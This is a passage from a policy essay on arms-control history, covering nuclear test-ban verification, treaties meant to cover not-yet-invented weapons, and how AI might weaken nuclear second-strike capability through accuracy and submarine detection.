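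An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much the four extra inspections would have helped. Suppose that seismographs leave 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, five of which are secret tests, and that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they inspect one. Three inspections would give them a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 55% chance. If better seismographs cut the unexplained tremors to 20, including the same five tests, three inspections would give them a 60% chance. On these numbers, better seismographs would help slightly more than the extra inspections, without requiring the Soviet Union to admit more foreign inspectors.

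The negotiators might have failed even if they had agreed on the number of inspections. They also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the complete ban that the United States proposed in 1962 and 1963.

### The bargain of 1963

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they initialled in Moscow on 25 July bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could monitor the other with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Senator Albert Gore had suggested a partial ban as early as November 1958. Teller had said in his 1960 speech that the United States could stop atmospheric tests, because it would know whether the Soviets had stopped too. But he testified against the treaty in August 1963, largely because he thought it would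 hold back missile defence.

The three governments accepted some risk of hidden tests when they signed the treaty. American scientists had concluded in 1959 that a state could conceal explosions of up to 500 kilotons in space, and the United States launched its first satellites for detecting such tests in October 1963, after the signing.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, would support the treaty only with four safeguards. The United States would continue an ambitious programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and get better at detecting violations. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

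Better detection mainly guarded against cheating, but the other three safeguards would also help if the Soviets made an unforeseen breakthrough within the rules. American scientists who kept testing might make the same discovery, and strong laboratories would help them understand it and respond. An AI agreement could include similar hedges.

A large drawback of the first safeguard was that the Soviets could also keep testing underground. Teller had argued that experiments produced weapons nobody could predict, and both countries could still perform most of those experiments. The United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to prevent new weapons.

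### The complete ban and the Senate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Because the United States would no longer be able to hedge by testing, it adopted a new set of six safeguards in 1995. It replaced tests with computer simulation, laboratory experiments and data from past explosions. It could also withdraw from the treaty if its supreme national interests required it. The National Research Council later criticised the safeguards for leaving out the capacity to produce weapons and for giving Congress no way to check whether the government was carrying them out.

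In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its own weapons reliable without tests. The treaty can't enter into force unless the United States ratifies it.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) examined these doubts. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the academy's panel found a "high probability" of detecting any test of 1 kiloton or more. The panel also compared secret testing by some countries under the treaty with two alternatives, full compliance and no treaty, and asked how much of the benefit of full compliance cheaters could take away.

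### What each secret test could achieve

The panel assessed what a country could learn from a secret test, depending on the test's size and the country's experience. The National Research Council updated this analysis in 2012. The analysis uses a few technical terms. A simple fission weapon gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium atoms. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient, and a thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger second stage. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accident that detonates its chemical explosive at a single point causes almost no nuclear explosion.

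The main entries in the 2012 version were as follows. An experienced tester could also achieve everything in the column for an inexperienced one.

| Size of explosion | Could a country hide it? | Inexperienced tester | Experienced tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear explosion | The treaty allows it | Simple, bulky fission weapons | Limited insight into boosted designs |
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests and checks on some simple fission designs |
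| 1 to 100 tons | Perhaps, depending on the place | Safety tests and work on simple fission designs | Weapons with yields well below 1 kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Probably not without muffling | Better implosion designs | Compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | A start on small boosted weapons | Small boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of these weapons and advanced strategic concepts |

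The tests that are easiest to hide achieve the least. The National Academy of Sciences thought Russia and China would be the best at hiding tests and could learn the most from them, but that secret testing would add little to the threat they already posed. Russia could secretly develop light battlefield weapons of up to 1 or 2 kilotons, but China couldn't develop a new warhead with tests that small. India might be able to hide a test of about 1 kiloton, but would need larger ones to master boosted or thermonuclear weapons. The panel thought North Korea would struggle to hide even a 1-kiloton test, because it had no suitable salt deposits and hard rock would probably leak radioactive gas.

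A country can also build a crude bomb without nuclear tests. The United States had never tested the type of uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six uranium bombs without testing them.

The National Research Council also estimated how large a test a cheater could hide. In geologically stable regions, a well-contained explosion of Y kilotons in hard rock has a seismic magnitude of about 4.45 + log₁₀ Y. In 2007 the treaty's main seismic network had a 90% chance of detecting magnitude 3.4, or about 90 tons, across Asia, Europe and North Africa. To keep the chance of detection to 10%, a cheater would have to stay at magnitude 3.0, or about 35 tons. Muffling the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock would raise that limit to between 0.7 and 1.4 kilotons. With seismographs within about 1,600 kilometres, it would fall to between 100 and 200 tons.

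The chance of getting caught also rises with each test. If the outcomes are independent, a cheater with a 90% chance of hiding each test has an 81% chance of hiding two, a 73% chance of hiding three and a 35% chance of hiding ten. This matters because the council judged that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton before it could trust a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of its past tests.

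During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American laboratories secretly carried out 46 experiments with nuclear yields below a pound of TNT, to solve safety problems in weapons already in production. Eisenhower had decided that these didn't count as weapons tests. Russian accounts describe similar Soviet experiments in 1960, which measured how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. So both governments did nuclear experiments that the other couldn't detect, and neither is known to have found a revolutionary weapon that way. The council couldn't identify any significant advantage from tests below one ton, though it thought they might help Russia maintain or modernise its existing weapons.

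### Technical surprise and the critics

In 2002, the panel concluded that secret testing would take away very little of the benefit of a ban. It thought the worst case under a treaty was far less dangerous than the worst case without one, in which many more countries might acquire advanced nuclear weapons.

The National Research Council dealt with surprise more directly in 2012. It accepted that nobody could rule out a surprise from secret nuclear work, with or without the treaty. It then asked which threats could arise without warning and whether renewed American testing would help counter them. Its examples were a simple fission weapon, a tested design that one country passed to another, and a new Russian battlefield weapon. In each case, the council thought the United States could respond just as well without testing. This reasoning is close to Nitze's test for effective verification.

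A new type of strategic weapon would be more worrying, but the council thought its developers would need tests large enough for the United States to detect. The council concluded that the country would have "effective protection against technical surprises" as long as it kept its expertise and its scientists studied what rivals might be doing. It acknowledged that this conclusion rested on the best current understanding of how states develop nuclear weapons.

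Soon after the council's report came out, Robinson, Foster and Scheber disputed the case for the treaty at a Heritage Foundation event (*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2012). Robinson and Foster had each run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the dispute was among experts rather than between experts and politicians.

The two academy studies report critics' objection that Russia might use secret tests to keep its weapons reliable while American weapons deteriorated. The academy panel answered that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, so cheating wouldn't give Russia an advantage. Critics also objected that the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and that Russia may think it allows very small ones. The State Department replied in 2011 that all the nuclear powers had understood the treaty to ban any nuclear yield. But seismographs can't show whether a country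 is keeping to that understanding, and experts have disagreed for 50 years about how large a muffled test a state could hide.

### What the list settled

The table of possible gains provides a partial answer to Teller's question about what inspectors should inspect. Under a test ban, they look for nuclear explosions. They don't have to know what weapon a country is working on, because they will detect any large test it needs. A test ban can therefore restrict some nuclear weapons that nobody has thought of, by restricting the experiments needed to develop them.

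That works only if important new nuclear weapons need large tests. The evidence that they do comes from weapons people already know how to build, so it can't rule out a new weapon whose principle could be proved in a laboratory. Teller also mentioned possibilities in "many other fields", but a rival could pursue those with or without a test ban.

Even Teller's point about unpredictable experiments partly supports a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that every nuclear test has a 1% chance of leading to a discovery that upsets the balance. If the Soviet Union openly carried out 40 tests in a year, it would have a 33% chance of making such a discovery. If a ban left it with only two hidden tests, the chance would be 2%, and probably lower because hidden tests have to be small. Someone who mainly feared a Soviet discovery should therefore have favoured the ban. But the United States would also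 give up its own chance of making the discovery first, so someone who expected it to win an open competition might reasonably oppose the ban.

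## How have treaties covered weapons that did not yet exist?

A test ban can hold back unknown weapons by prohibiting the experiments needed to develop them. But most weapons can be developed without tests that instruments could detect from another continent, so drafters have also tried to cover future weapons through a treaty's wording or by setting up a body to deal with them as they appear. More often, drafters have listed only the weapons they knew about.

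### Listing known weapons

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, allowed the German army 204 field guns and 84 light howitzers and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It didn't mention long-range rockets, which nobody had yet built. Ten years later the German army began studying rockets, and in September 1944 it started firing V-2 ballistic missiles at Paris and London.

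Walter Dornberger, who ran the German army's rocket programme, later recalled in *The German V-2* (1963) that the Germans had wanted a superior new weapon that the Treaty of Versailles didn't prohibit. Historians accept that the treaty encouraged the army's interest in rockets. An interview published by the National WWII Museum describes a small army, badly hampered by Versailles, that looked into exotic technologies. Rockets also seemed a way to make up for the army's shortage of artillery.

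The absence of rockets from the treaty's list probably explains the start of the German rocket programme better than its growth. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet said the army may at first have wanted to bombard cities with poison gas, though no documents survive from that period. Versailles banned German poison gas outright, so officers who wanted this can't have cared much about obeying the treaty. Germany was also secretly testing tanks, aircraft and gas in the Soviet Union, all of which were on the list. Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927, before the rocket research began. Hitler publicly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935, a year before Dornberger settled the V-2's size and range. A ban on rockets might have delayed the early work, but Germany would probably have broken it as it broke the ban on tanks.

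The V-2 was also a poor weapon. A HistoryNet historian calls it a very inefficient way to deliver a one-ton bomb, with a probable error of about ten miles. An American B-17 bomber could carry perhaps six times that weight.

Naval treaties are a clearer example of states competing in weapons that a treaty leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for CSBA, a Washington think tank, finds that the naval powers then competed in the areas the treaty had not limited. Negotiators tried to close some of these gaps at conferences in 1930 and 1935, but Edelman thinks they largely failed to keep up with technology or politics.

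Negotiators also leave out weapons they know about because they can't agree on them. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed at Vladivostok to cap each side's long-range missiles and bombers at 2,400, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. They did not limit the number of warheads, although both governments knew about them. Firmage and Henry calculated in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975) that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more without breaking the cap.

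### Banning a purpose

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration banning projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Because the troops had fired no projectiles, Germany could claim to have complied with the wording of the declaration.

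The drafters of Versailles learned from this. They banned German production of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Diplomats reused those words in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons in war. Versailles did not cover rockets, but this phrase was broad enough to cover nerve agents, which Gerhard Schrader discovered 11 years after the protocol.

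Modern conventions on chemical and biological weapons rely on a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans things by their intended use and so covers items not yet invented. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, the convention lets a waterworks store tonnes of chlorine but bans an army from filling shells with it.

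In 1973, a year after the biological convention opened for signature, American scientists showed that they could transfer genes between organisms and copy them in bacteria. Soviet scientists later used genetic engineering to try to make germs that resisted antibiotics. Nobody had to amend the convention to cover this work, because its rule already applied to any germ without a peaceful justification.

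The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention anyway, through a program called Biopreparat. The convention has no inspectors, and many of Biopreparat's buildings and machines would also have suited a vaccine factory. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western experts didn't take the danger very seriously. In 1975, while the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, Firmage and Henry cited the convention as an example of diplomats wasting their energy on banning weapons that weren't "even feasible for serious use".

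President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Other negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

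The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and it combines the purpose rule with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. A state may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for permitted purposes such as medical research, and it must let inspectors into the main sites that make them.

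Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret from the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist in the programme, helped reveal their existence in 1992, but the negotiators didn't put them on the schedules. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility but didn't argue that an unlisted poison was legal. In November 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to the schedules, which they had never changed before. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related compound that the new lists didn't include. The purpose rule covered both poisons, but inspectors had no routine way to look for unlisted agents, and both came to light because someone used them.

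Under a purpose rule, states can also disagree about which purposes are acceptable. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia defended this as law enforcement. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, by majority vote, that the permission excludes spraying chemicals of this kind.

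### Providing for unknown principles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was unusual because its drafters planned for weapons whose physics they didn't know. It defined an ABM system as a system to counter long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III limited where each side could deploy such systems. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying them at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

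The two governments added an understanding, Agreed Statement D, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published. It covered future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says it required the two sides to discuss specific limits on such systems in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's US–Soviet forum. Neither side could deploy these systems until both agreed to amend the treaty.

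This clause became important when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was to include lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new physical concepts. Harbour explains in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that McFarlane thought this interpretation would give the project more freedom in its early stages. The next day Nitze pointed out in a memorandum to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that the administration had been telling Congress and its allies the opposite.

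Both readings allowed research but prohibited deploying a new kind of system without a further agreement. They differed over development and testing.

| Where the new system is based | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed site on land | Development and testing allowed | Development and testing allowed |
| At sea, in the air, in space or on a mobile launcher | Development and testing banned | Development and testing allowed |

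*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (May 1987), a paper with the same title as Nitze's memorandum, argues for the broad reading. It contends that the treaty's definition must cover only the technology of 1972, because Statement D would be superfluous if the definition already covered future systems. Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the word "currently" showed the three components to be examples. In their view, Statement D still had a purpose because it stopped each side from deploying a laser at a fixed site where it could legally test one.

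The narrow reading fits the wording better. The treaty defines a system by its function and then lists what it "currently" contains, which implies that the contents may change. But the drafters could have prevented the argument by writing that Article V applied to systems of any kind, whenever invented.

The Soviet government called the American plan a violation, many European allies objected, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice but still considered the broad one correct. Congress then refused to pay for tests that only the broad reading would allow, and the Clinton administration formally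 returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

Soviet negotiators read the treaty even more strictly. According to an American official's summary in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they treated every system that the treaty didn't expressly permit as banned, and thought that Statement D could not authorise new ones.

Nitze came to think that both governments were arguing about the wrong thing. In 1987 he and John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the 1972 delegation, agreed that the real question was what counts as a "component", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A laser on a test bench is not a weapon, but a powerful enough laser could replace an interceptor. Nitze said he and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov had discussed setting a threshold for each technology. The treaty already had a threshold of three million for radars, calculated by multiplying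 average power in watts by the antenna's area in square metres. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna would reach it at an average power of 30,000 watts.

Such thresholds replace a vague clause with a specific list, which the two sides can write after they have seen the technology. They did this in the 1990s, when the United States was building defences against shorter-range missiles. Under agreements signed in 1997, the treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second, as long as nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country still had to decide for itself whether its systems with faster interceptors complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

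The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a national defence that used interceptor missiles and radars, technologies the drafters already knew in 1972. The two sides never had to argue over a finished laser defence, because neither built one. Article V helped restrain testing of new kinds of defence for years, but only because Congress and US allies insisted on the narrow reading.

### Agreeing to talk

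New START had a weaker provision. Under Article V, if either side believed that a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging, it had the right to raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met. The other side didn't have to stop work or accept a limit.

The ABM Treaty barred either side from deploying a defence based on a new principle until both agreed on limits, whereas New START left a new kind of offensive weapon legal until both sides agreed to restrict it. Under New START, the country that had built the weapon could therefore keep it legal by refusing to agree.

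In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons. Russia accepted that New START covered two of them: Sarmat, a heavy missile, and Avangard, a glider that separates from its ballistic missile and flies to its target through the atmosphere. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, were neither ballistic missiles nor heavy bombers, the only categories the treaty limited. American officials wanted limits on these too, but Russian officials replied that this would need an amendment.

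The United States had similarly protected its freedom to develop new weapons. During the negotiations, it declared that it would not treat future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as "new kinds" of arms unless they otherwise met the treaty's definitions. It was then developing fast gliders with conventional warheads, which worried Russia. Each government wanted a clause that would let it question the other's new weapons without restricting its own.

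Some American experts wanted to extend New START only briefly in 2021, on the condition that Russia negotiate about weapons the treaty didn't cover, including Russia's exotic ones. The Biden administration agreed to a full five years without conditions to keep the existing limits. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the commission stopped meeting. Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without having limited either weapon.

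Consultation still has some value. Avangard could have caused a long dispute about definitions, but the two sides settled the question by looking at the weapon. However, Avangard was a glider on top of a missile that the treaty already counted. Talks are least likely to succeed for a weapon that gives one side a large advantage, since that side has the most to lose from a limit.

### Banning weapons in advance

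The 1899 conference at The Hague also banned dropping projectiles and explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The phrase "other new methods" covered the aeroplane more than four years before the Wright brothers flew one. The conference limited the ban to five years at the suggestion of William Crozier, an American army officer. He argued that bombs couldn't be aimed from the balloons of the time but might be from later aircraft, and that accurate bombing could shorten battles and save lives.

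Governments had much better aircraft to consider when they met again in 1907. They renewed the declaration until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan didn't sign. In November 1911, an Italian pilot in Libya carried out the first bombing raid from an aeroplane. The declaration was well drafted, but states lost interest in it as the weapon became useful.

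A ban on blinding lasers has lasted much longer. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. China was then marketing a laser that could injure eyes, and the United States cancelled development of another that month. CNAS counts the protocol among the most successful arms control measures, partly because a simple ban makes clear what everyone must avoid. It counts attempts to limit the bombing of cities as failures because states found the limits impractical to follow in war.

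Armies gave up little under the protocol banning blinding lasers. They may still use lasers to dazzle enemies temporarily, guide bombs and destroy equipment, and the protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses. CNAS finds that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to control it. States can most easily agree to ban a weapon in advance when they expect little from it, so the past successes are a poor guide to whether they would ban a decisive one.

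The Soviet Union made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in 1975, when it asked the UN General Assembly to support a treaty against all new types of weapons of mass destruction. In 1948, a UN commission had defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. In theory, a treaty based on that definition would have covered any number of unforeseen weapons.

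Western governments objected that such a ban would be too vague to verify. Inspectors wouldn't know what to look for, and might have to enter every advanced laboratory. Governments could also disagree about whether a weapon was new or an improved version of an old one. Western governments preferred to negotiate a separate treaty whenever a specific danger appeared. The Soviet Union later added examples to its draft, such as particle beams and very low-frequency sound, but this didn't persuade the critics.

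The objection was reasonable, though in 1972 Western governments had accepted a biological weapons convention without inspectors. The Soviet Union was then preparing to violate that convention, so the West would have had little reason to trust another unverified promise. In 1979 the two superpowers jointly proposed a treaty covering only weapons that scatter radioactive material, but governments never completed that treaty either.

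The Soviet proposal would also have missed some of the most worrying surprises. A method for finding submarines could threaten second-strike capability, but it isn't a weapon of mass destruction because it doesn't kill anyone. A rule that protects a target can cover such methods. The ABM Treaty, for example, banned interference by any means with the satellites each side used to check compliance. But such a rule restricts only the use of a weapon, so a state could still develop one and keep it ready in case it decided to break the rule.

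### Preventive arms control

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and peace researcher, argues for assessing new technologies before armed forces deploy them, which he calls preventive arms control in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (2020). It has the same goals as other arms control, chiefly preventing war, but applies them to weapons that armed forces might deploy in the future.

Scientists first ask what military uses a technology might have. They then ask whether those uses would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, start an arms race, or give rivals a reason to strike first. They also consider dangers to people, society and the environment outside war. If the risks are serious enough, governments can negotiate a limit before any army depends on the weapon. Altmann finds preventive elements in the nuclear test bans, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and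 biological weapons. He hopes such successes would also make it easier to reduce existing weapons.

He admits that these efforts haven't slowed military technology in general, probably because governments trusted their own strength more than cooperation. He estimates that the United States spends around $70 billion a year on military research and development, nearly two-thirds of the world total. A leading power that expects to win a race for new weapons has a reason to resist limits set in advance, even if its rivals' responses later leave it less safe.

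Early limits also have to fit the technology. Altmann thinks rules for nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, would have to be specific to each field that uses it. Numerical limits would not work for cyber weapons because armies can copy them too easily. For weapons that choose their own targets, he suggests that verification may have to rely on investigations after an attack.

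Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, also concludes that no single agreement could cover all the technologies that threaten nuclear stability. He suggests starting with research and unofficial meetings of experts, then moving to official talks, voluntary restraint by individual states and finally binding treaties. This would let governments learn about a technology before they try to define it, but the weapon could arrive before they agree on a treaty.

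Preventive arms control can reduce the number of unforeseen technologies, because assessors who systematically look for military uses will find some that treaty drafters would have missed. It can't help with weapons that the assessors also miss. Like the Pentagon's forecasters, the assessors also have to pick out the few possibilities that matter.

### An authority that does its own research

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would keep looking for new dangers. The authority would own or control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for the report. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the consultants who wrote it, including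 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The consultants thought inspectors would fail if they only policed other people's factories. Countries would have legitimate reasons to run plants that could also serve a bomb programme, so inspectors would have to judge each country's motives. Under the plan, any country that mined uranium or ran such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would only have had to show who was running a laboratory, rather than prove what it was for, as a general purpose criterion requires.

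The consultants also wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research, including research on atomic explosives. Otherwise a country might find a new route to a bomb that the authority's staff wouldn't recognise. The research would also attract able scientists, who might not want to spend their careers as inspectors. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as knowledge grew, and wanted the authority to keep redrawing it. They needed that flexibility themselves, because they had overestimated how well chemists could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs.

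After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people had been looking for it. Inspectors with broad practical knowledge are more likely to notice both old methods and new ones.

Nobody has tried the full plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and it rejected the inspections and the loss of its veto. Firmage and Henry, who admired the plan, thought it demanded more inspection and enforcement than any state would accept.

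The research authority's scientists might have invented the weapons that the plan was supposed to prevent, and a spy or defector could have taken the knowledge home. A country could also have seized the authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that a seizure would warn the others and leave them with plants of their own. The plan suited nuclear weapons particularly well because they all depend on a few scarce materials, such as uranium, that an authority could control. An authority meant to prevent unforeseen weapons of every kind would have no equivalent materials to control.

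### The methods compared

| Method | Strength | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| List of weapons (Versailles, Washington Naval Treaty) | Both sides know what to count | Rivalry moves to whatever the list leaves out |
| General purpose criterion (biological and chemical conventions) | Covers substances nobody has invented yet | Purpose is hard to see, and Biopreparat broke the rule for years |
| Clause on unknown principles (ABM Treaty) | New systems stay undeployed until both sides agree | Loose wording led to a dispute over testing |
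| Right to consult (New START) | Can settle how to count a variation on a known weapon | The inventor can refuse, as Russia did over Poseidon |
| Ban on a specific weapon in advance (balloons, blinding lasers) | Armies don't yet depend on the weapon | States abandon the ban if the weapon proves useful |
| Ban on all new weapons of mass destruction (Soviet proposal) | Needs no list of technologies | Too vague to verify, and misses surprises that aren't weapons of mass destruction |
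| Protection of a target (ABM Treaty's rule on satellites) | Covers any means of attack | Leaves states free to develop the means |
| Preventive arms control (Altmann) | Finds some dangers before deployment | Someone has to think of the weapon first |
| Authority with its own research (Acheson–Lilienthal) | Staff can recognise new dangers and redraw the rules | Governments wouldn't give up enough control to create it |

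## Which known technologies could AI turn into a threat to nuclear deterrence?

Analysts have written openly for years about five ways to weaken a rival's second-strike capability. A state could build more accurate weapons, find submarines, track mobile missile launchers, defend itself against missiles, or hack the systems that carry launch orders. AI could help with all five, though not equally.

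In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that advances in accuracy and sensing had already made nuclear forces more vulnerable to attack, a case they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them (for example, in reinforced underground silos), hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press think that better accuracy defeats hardening and better sensors make hiding more difficult, while arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. They conclude that further cuts could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy while its non-nuclear weapons and sensors kept improving.

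Two recent analyses disagree about how much AI would add to the threat. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead would have the resources to pursue several of these routes at once, and so could disarm a rival. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive.

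### More accurate weapons

A hardened silo can survive a near miss. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If each shot were independent, the 1985 force would have needed 25 warheads per silo to reach a 90% chance, or 5,000 warheads for 200 silos. In practice, even that many wouldn't have worked, because the first explosions would have wrecked many of the later warheads.

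Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the explosive energy, so a missile that lands ten times closer needs a thousandth of the energy. Quantum sensors can measure tiny changes in motion, and Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect them to become practical for navigation within 10 to 20 years. If engineers could fit them to warheads that steer themselves at the end of their flight, the typical miss might shrink from about 100 metres to a few metres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attack on American silos would kill 1 to 7 million people with today's warheads, but 10,000 to 40,000 with the much smaller warheads this accuracy would allow.

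Pimpale uses a similar figure to argue that leaders might become more willing to attempt a disarming strike. But the lower estimate covers only attacks on silos. An attacker that wanted to prevent retaliation would also have to hit bomber bases and deeply buried command posts, which would still require large warheads. Fetter and Sankaran think such a comprehensive attack would still kill several million people.

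AI probably adds less to accuracy than to the other routes, since missiles are already accurate enough to threaten silos, but it might help engineers shrink the new sensors sooner. The defender can't jam this guidance, because the missile doesn't rely on any outside signal. Instead, the defender can put more of its missiles on trucks and submarines, or plan to launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. That policy is risky because warning systems make mistakes. During the Carter administration, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from telephoning the president about hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned it was a false alarm.

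### Finding submarines

Accuracy doesn't help against a target that nobody can find. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their argument to America's missile submarines. These submarines are the hardest part of the arsenal to attack. One of them could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose most of its large cities.

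American submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening, but the ocean is noisy and getting noisier, and the submarines are getting quieter. Winter-Levy says the submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

Pimpale hopes that radar satellites could spot the waves a submarine makes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran are much more doubtful. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But a submarine 100 metres deep and moving at 5 knots makes no detectable waves, so a crew can hide from the radar by going slow and deep. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather.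 He accepts that satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull, but only from nearby. The hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that is 1,000 times more sensitive can detect the hull only 10 times further away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a sensor would raise the range from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres, if operators could filter out natural changes in the Earth's field, which are far stronger than the submarine's signal.

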